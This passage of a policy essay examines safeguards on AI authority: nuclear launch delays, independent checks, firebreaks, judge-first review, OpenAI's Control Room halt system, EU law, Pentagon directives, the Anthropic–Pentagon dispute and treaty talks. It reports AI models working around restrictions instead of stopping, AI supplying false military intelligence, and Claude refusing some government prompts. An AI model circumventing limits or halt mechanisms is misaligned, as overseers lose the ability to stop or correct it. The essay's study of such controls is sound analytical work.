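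The calculation assumes that the controllers fail independently. If all ten run the same software, one flaw could affect them together, which is why Torges also wants forces to avoid any single shared vulnerability. Buying ten different systems costs more, and they may work together less well. Limiting force also doesn't ensure that the permitted act is right, since one drone can still kill the wrong family.

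Utah's acne pilot has a similar limit, because even if the software failed completely, it could not prescribe a heart drug.

Automated barriers restrict particular acts rather than amounts of force. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The article warns, for example, that an autonomous weapon could provoke a nuclear reply by attacking sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces. A firebreak could block attacks on any site on a list of such targets, at any hour and at any speed.

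The firebreak is only as reliable as its list of protected sites. An attacker may not know that an ordinary radar station also provides nuclear warning, and the outdated record of the school in Minab shows how long a wrong label can go uncorrected. Escalation can also come from an act that no list would cover, such as sinking an ordinary warship at a tense moment. A firebreak is therefore more convincing as protection for known sites than as a general guarantee against escalation.

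### Checking whether the order is right

Command would be somewhat sounder if the leader could not act without the agreement of a second person at the top. Much depends on that person's independence. A defence minister who reads the same screen as the president will probably make the same mistake, and one whom the president can dismiss at once may not feel free to disagree.

A second source of information addresses the first of those problems. In September 2026 CNN reported that, during the war with Iran, AI had given the US military false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, uses the case to show the limits of relying on a human in the loop, while Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats it as a near-catastrophe between nuclear powers. An officer can reject a false report much more easily with evidence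 from outside the system that produced it.

Several checks together are much more reliable if they fail independently. Suppose a country has one serious false warning a year and three checks, each of which misses one false warning in ten. If the checks are independent, one warning in 1,000 gets past all three, and the chance of this happening at least once in a century is about 10%. If two of the checks use the same data and always fail together, the country effectively has two checks, though the organisation running them can easily believe it has three. One warning in 100 then gets through, and the chance over a century rises to 63%.

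The other way to check an order is a compulsory delay. The equipment waits a set time before carrying out the order, and the leader can cancel it during the wait. Shanahan notes that a leader might have only minutes if the plan is to launch on a warning, but days or weeks in other nuclear crises, so the harm from a delay ranges from none to a great deal, depending on the case.

### One launch order, with and without the delay

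Suppose a country has missile submarines that would survive a surprise attack, and all of the safeguards above. Nuclear orders need the president's code and the defence minister's agreement, and take effect 30 minutes after both are given. Each order can release only one submarine's missiles, and a firebreak blocks AI systems from attacking nuclear sites on their own. One night the AI warning system malfunctions and falsely reports 200 incoming missiles. The times in this example are invented.

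| Time | What happens | With the delay | Without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The AI reports an attack | It has no link to the missiles, so officers read the report | The same |
| 2:05 | Officers brief the president | She has the AI's assessment and little else | The same |
| 2:10 | The president enters her code and the minister agrees | The 30 minutes begin | The order goes to the submarine |
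| 2:13 | Two officers aboard confirm that the order is genuine | The locks stay shut | The missiles leave |
| 2:15 | Radar should now see the attack, but the sky is empty | The president starts to doubt the warning | She learns that she was probably wrong |
| 2:30 | The enemy missiles should have landed, but nothing has exploded | She cancels the order | Her own missiles are landing |

Without the delay, nearly everything else still works as its designers intended. The AI launches nothing, the codes are genuine, two people agree at each end, and most of the arsenal stays unused, although one submarine can destroy many cities. The second source, the radar, is also correct, but its reading arrives two minutes too late. Removing the delay therefore removes most of the radar's value, because the reading is useful only while someone can still act on it.

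A sensible length for the delay therefore depends on when the next independent evidence will arrive. A ten-minute delay would have been long enough for the radar report but would have ended before the missiles were due to land, so the president would have had to choose between a computer's high-confidence warning and an empty radar screen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, says the world was fortunate that Stanislav Petrov had one alarm to weigh and "the time to doubt it". It suggests that an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once, which would use up the time Petrov had to doubt one.

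The delay is a disadvantage if the attack is real, because the president and the minister may be dead by 2:30 and any missiles in fixed silos may be destroyed. A country that depended on silos could hardly accept a delay longer than the incoming missiles' flight time. For the country with submarines, the delay still seems worthwhile, because the submarines can retaliate at 2:40 or the next day. The Arms Control Association wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and a delay like this would be one way to make that change hard to reverse in a panic.

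### When nobody answers

The system's designers have to decide what happens at 2:40 if the president has neither cancelled nor confirmed the order. If the order lapses, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing her within half an hour. If it goes ahead, a false alarm combined with a broken telephone line could start a war. Passing the decision to a surviving official, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, avoids both results, but that official may know very little.

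The United States has also delegated authority over nuclear weapons for emergencies. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers quote formerly top-secret instructions, based on a 1957 presidential authorisation, that let the armed forces use nuclear weapons when there was no time for the president or a stand-in to decide. The instructions gave this authority to people, not machines, but they show how a government that insists on the president's decision can make an exception for the situation in which that decision is hardest to obtain.

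No single fail-safe default suits every system. For nuclear weapons, doing nothing is usually safest, as long as retaliation remains possible later. But an aircraft flying towards a mountain will crash if its computer does nothing. In Dr Amin's hospital, an unanswered request could go to a second doctor's pager after ten seconds, which would be better than leaving the bed empty or letting the system assign it. A compulsory delay would make no sense when the transfer team must leave within thirty seconds, because waiting would do more harm than most mistakes.

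### Why leaders resist some safeguards

Torges thinks commanders have strong incentives to support integrity and containment, because these protect their own control of an army from strangers and faulty programs. Soundness restricts the commander, who usually has to consent to it, so it meets resistance. American practice fits this account well, since two people must act at the bottom of the chain of command but only one at the top.

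The resistance may depend on the safeguard, though. A minister's veto takes away part of the president's power. A delay that she alone can cancel leaves every choice with her and only slows her down, and it protects her from being remembered as the person who believed a false alarm. A second source of information does not restrict her at all. Reformers might have more success with a delay or a second source than with a veto, although a delay would do little to stop a president who still wants to start a war after half an hour.

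Torges also describes refusals further down the chain of command on narrow grounds such as legality. In an automated force, a machine would have to do the refusing. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, points out that how people turn the law into instructions for the AI then becomes critical, and that lawful orders can still have intolerable results. A machine that can refuse orders also has a kind of authority. This power is less dangerous than the power to launch, because a wrong refusal leaves time for a person to investigate, unlike a wrong launch. But an enemy who expected wrong refusals might be bolder, and a government could reasonably insist that a refusal should only send the order back to people for review.

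### Fail-safe reviews

Someone has to check that all these parts work together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are independent, comprehensive and periodic examinations of how well a nuclear force guards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use.

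According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI may mean that reviewers of nuclear systems can no longer assume that the systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, or that tests can adequately validate the technology. Commercial firms build much of the AI, and it interacts with many parts of the nuclear system, so reviewers cannot examine it like a single piece of hardware. Model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A useful review would need both groups, and probably a follow-up whenever a supplier changed the model.

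An article in War on the Rocks proposes a more exact standard, a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental nuclear launch. This would at least make governments add up risks that they now describe in words. But governments could not show from experience that they had met a strict ceiling. By the rule of thumb used for Utah's acne prescriptions, 80 years without an accidental launch are compatible with a risk of almost 4% a year. Reviewers would have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts, and, as in the example of the three checks, their answer can be far wrong if two parts share a weakness. The ceiling would be most useful for comparing designs, such as the same network with and without a delay.

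### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also protect the judgement of the person who approves a decision. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* argues that oversight usually means asking people to spot a machine's errors afterwards, and that this fails when the machine is reliable because people grow complacent and their attention fades. It proposes building the human contribution into the procedure, so that work cannot continue until a person has completed a set step, and recording each step. In its example of text analysis, people must refine the categories and discuss whether the results are valid.

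A judge-first design applies this idea to a single decision by hiding the AI's answer until the person has recorded their own. The experiment by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues with imaginary alien patients supports this design, but only for people under time pressure, so it may help most when people have little time to use it.

Having reviewers judge each case before they see the AI's answer takes roughly the time the software was supposed to save. A reviewer might need six minutes to judge a case unaided and one more to compare her answer with the AI's, but only two minutes to check an answer the AI has already given.

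| Method, for 100 cases | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|
| AI answers first in every case | 200 minutes |
| Reviewer answers first in every case | 700 minutes |
| Reviewer answers first in a random ten cases | 250 minutes |

The essays about the polluted water supply suggest a similar drawback, since waiting for the chatbot lowered the scores of people who had ten minutes but not of those who had 30. People may also become attached to their first answers. That might be why participants in the face-matching experiment, who always answered before seeing the system's answer, rejected so many good corrections, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that saw the system's answer first.

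Using the method on a random tenth of cases would reveal a reviewer who has stopped judging for herself, though it would not directly protect the other nine-tenths. If she disagrees with the AI in 15% of the cases she judges alone and overrules it in 1% of the rest, she is probably deferring to it. A headquarters could compare the two rates every week. Dr Amin has only thirty seconds, which is too short for this method, but the hospital could ask her to write down during calm hours how she would rank typical patients.

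### Rules inside the model and a switch outside it

Physical barriers stop only what their designers foresaw, so companies also try to train models to respect limits. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it intends to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than break a rule, and that Microsoft had not yet used the text in training.

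This ranking addresses the kind of pressure that built up on GPT-5.2 in its simulated wars. A model that accepts failing its task has less reason to try to get around a limit. The rule also works as a fail-safe default inside the model, and like any such default, it can itself do harm. If the model is steering an ambulance drone and fails the task, someone could die, so somebody must have decided beforehand that failing is still better than crossing the limit.

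A written rule, unlike a lock, works only if training succeeds, and nobody can yet inspect a model to confirm that it has. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that models have sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Even a model that follows its rules perfectly needs to know whose instructions count. Davidson's hard cases include compromised human authority and a slow chain of command. Deferring to people gives no protection if the wrong people are giving the orders, and it may help little if nobody with proper authority can answer in time.

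OpenAI's halt system works without the model's cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks its models' research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system works. Monitoring models watch the reasoning and actions of models in training. If they find a problem, they alert staff or pause the job themselves, depending on the risk. When a stopped job next requests output, the computers running the model check the job's permission and reject the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because those computers store permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

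If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it is working again. That default suits research, where losing an hour of computing is annoying but harms nobody. It would suit a hospital much less, because one fault could shut down the system in every ward at once. According to 凤凰网, the mechanism covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while its public services use a different arrangement with their own means of shutdown. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes it as one of several layers, including isolated research environments and close monitoring of models that OpenAI's staff use.

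Stopping a model's output does not undo what the model has already done. A 35-second halt is quick for a research job that runs for days, but Dr Amin's transfer team would have left five seconds before it took effect. A halt system therefore works best with a delay on irreversible acts that is longer than the time it takes to stop them. A halt system also leaves control with whoever runs it. OpenAI chose to build Control Room and can redesign it, just as a president who accepts a 30-minute delay in peacetime can order engineers to shorten it before a war.

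## Laws, contracts and treaties under pressure

A limit that people impose on themselves is easy to lift, but harder if someone else has to agree to the change or an outsider can go to court over a breach. Laws, military directives, supply contracts and treaties differ greatly on both points, and in what they allow during an emergency.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules for health data are stricter. If Dr Amin's hospital were in the EU and let a system assign the bed by itself, it would need either the patients' explicit consent,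 which an unconscious patient cannot give, or a law allowing the practice in the public interest.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in the word "solely", which seemed to let a bank avoid the limit by having an employee click "yes" on every credit score. The case arose because a borrower was able to sue after a bank refused them a loan based on a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The bank had formally made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, advice that people nearly always follow can count as AI authority.

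The GDPR lets national laws restrict the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, for reasons such as defence and public security. In May 2020 Hungary suspended this and other data rights for data it processed to fight the coronavirus, until its state of emergency ended. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the exception for decisions necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision. That change would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

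Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including software for emergency patient triage, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention algorithm aversion. It sets no minimum time for a review, so a hospital could argue that thirty seconds is enough.

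This limit has not yet taken effect. The EU first planned to apply it from 2 August 2026, then postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not apply to a program that only picks targets for an army, though it could apply if the police used the same program.

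### A directive that the Pentagon can rewrite

The main US limit on autonomous weapons is an internal order, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and testing under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. Human-supervised defences for bases and ships are exempt. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals, but not the legal review.

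Supporters of a hard prohibition distrust such exceptions, but an army losing soldiers to drones every day may not be able to wait months for signatures. The directive never required a person to approve each target, so a waiver would mainly remove a check on whether the weapon works.

The people bound by the directive can also change it, and the president ordered an update in June 2026. The Pentagon must tell Congress about changes within 30 days but does not need its approval. Congress could turn the directive into a statute, but even a statute may carry no penalty, as with section 1638 on nuclear weapons.

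| Limit | Who can change it | Who can sue over it | What happens in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The European Parliament and member governments | The person affected | A national law can restrict the right |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The European Parliament and member governments | Regulators can impose fines, and people can complain to them | Authorities can allow a system into use before its usual assessment |
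| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon or the president | Almost certainly nobody outside the government | The deputy secretary can waive the approvals |
| A supplier's contract | The two parties | The two parties | Whatever the contract says |
| A treaty | Its member states | Other member states, if a court has jurisdiction | Some treaties delay withdrawal during a war |

### The demand for "any lawful use"

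A contract can set limits that the law does not. Anthropic had supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and its terms for the Pentagon barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce the terms.

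In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate dispute was therefore about who had the right to rule these uses out.

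On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work on security grounds, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

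Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but he required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

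OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence of what the deal allows. But Anthropic's refusal could limit only the use of Claude, so the Pentagon could still seek the same uses from another supplier.

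### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic that define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while section 4713 of the title on public contracts covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban on 26 March 2026. On 27 August she ruled both unlawful, finding that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Officials had at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a military operation. When the company showed that it had no access to deployed models, they then said it might supply a "poisoned" update. The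 day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

Those rulings did not affect the section 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had refused to suspend on 8 April. The judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Michael could therefore say that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports.

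On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute about an operation overseas had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

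Judge Lin had found what appear to be the same events much less alarming. Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

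On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling leaves the designation in place until the court acts.

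The ruling may affect companies other than Anthropic. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability could help justify the designation, and one called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. If opacity were enough to justify the designation, officials could exclude almost any AI supplier. The third judge, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

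The majority's reasoning also means that companies that make their models' limits hard to remove could give the Pentagon grounds to exclude them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, for example, would have a model fail a task rather than break a rule. The more reliably a model does this, the more reason a military customer has to worry that it will refuse an order.

### Elected officials or suppliers

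Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. His principle, that elected government and law should set military limits, follows from the argument from legitimacy, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, a commander might also have to follow several sets of rules in one operation. Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a private company could have had to decide within minutes whether the armed forces could use a weapon.

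The weakness of this position is that an "any lawful use" clause may rule out less than people expect. The laws of war still apply, but US policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on them. Until Congress passes a stricter law, the department that wants to use the system sets much of the limit itself. Voters can object at the next election, but only if they learn how the department is using the system.

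Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse uses it judges unsafe. A company that trained and tested a model should know a good deal about how the model fails. An engine maker can refuse to sell an engine for an aircraft that is too heavy for it without taking control of the air force's decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

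But a refusal comes closer to a veto when the buyer has no good alternative or would need six months to remove the product from its systems. A supplier's reasons may also go beyond safety. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Another company's values might lead it to refuse to help defend an ally, even if most voters wanted that ally defended.

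The two principles are compatible as long as each side can decline to do business with the other. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic did not claim a right to Pentagon contracts. It is harder to say whether the government may also discourage others from dealing with a company that refuses. Government lawyers later said that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. But before the March injunction, one of Anthropic's partners had replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons.

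Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures against it stood. It kept its limit anyway, but a company that depended more on defence work might have agreed to the demands.

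### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A treaty would bind the government itself, so it could stop a government from avoiding a limit by changing suppliers. The most important talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2026, its members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

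The legal news site Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

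Russia has a point, because the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. A government that expects its machines to make fewer mistakes than its soldiers might also fear that a ban would lead to more deaths. But existing law does not say how much time or information a person needs before approving a target, and voluntary norms would let each state decide for itself.

The conference worked by consensus, so one state could block a text that the other 127 wanted, and supporters had to keep weakening their proposal until no state objected. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. Løvold favours binding rules and blames both countries.

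| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
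| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. States adopted the final text on 21 November. It gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, and any of them can block that too. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward", given that consensus ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

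The majority could have refused such a weak text, but may have accepted it because a treaty without Russia and the United States would leave two of the largest military powers unbound. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines. After CCW talks disappointed many of them in 1996, a group negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention. Most states eventually joined the ban, though Russia, China and the United States did not.

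The landmine treaty also shows how states can abandon a binding limit under pressure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends. These rules prevent a hasty withdrawal in an emergency, but they also give a government that fears war a reason to leave early.

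### Why both sides may drop a limit that both want

Suppose two rival states each have a rule that a person must properly review every strike. Each can keep the rule or drop it to act faster. The table shows how each state fares on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is better for that state.

| | State B keeps the limit | State B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps the limit | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
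| State A drops the limit | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Dropping the limit raises A's score from 3 to 4 if B keeps it, and from 0 to 1 if B drops it too. A therefore does better by dropping the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept the limit. This can happen even if neither government is reckless or thinks that machines decide better than people. AI companies can face a similar choice, since a company that refuses a contract may lose it to a rival.

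A promise changes none of these scores, but verification can. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a state that drops the limit before it gains any advantage. The other state then drops the limit too, and both get 1. If B keeps the limit, A's expected score from secretly dropping it is:

1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than 3 when *p* is above one-third, so inspectors who caught only half of all violations would be enough. If dropping the limit alone were worth 10 points instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of violations.

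Even good inspections do not guarantee that the states will cooperate. If one state expects the other to drop the limit, it still does better by dropping it too. Each state needs a reason to expect the other to comply from the start, and a public treaty can help provide one.

The scores also vary between decisions. A leader who automated a nuclear launch would risk an accident and might gain very little. If a state scored only 2 points for dropping that limit while its rival kept it, it would have no reason to do so, which may be one reason governments give nuclear pledges so readily. Speed is a much clearer advantage when an army has thousands of targets to approve, so a limit on automating those approvals probably needs verification more.

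A requirement that a person approve each strike is hard to verify without access to the code, as Herbert Lin warned. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Inspectors could instead look for evidence of what people did. For example, weapons could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, what information they saw and how long they took, and a neutral body could examine a sample after the fighting.

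Those records would come too late to prevent the first violation, and armies would be reluctant to share them. They might still deter a state that expected sanctions or another conflict with the same rival. The experts in Geneva could start designing and testing such records in 2027, before states agree whether the instrument will be binding.
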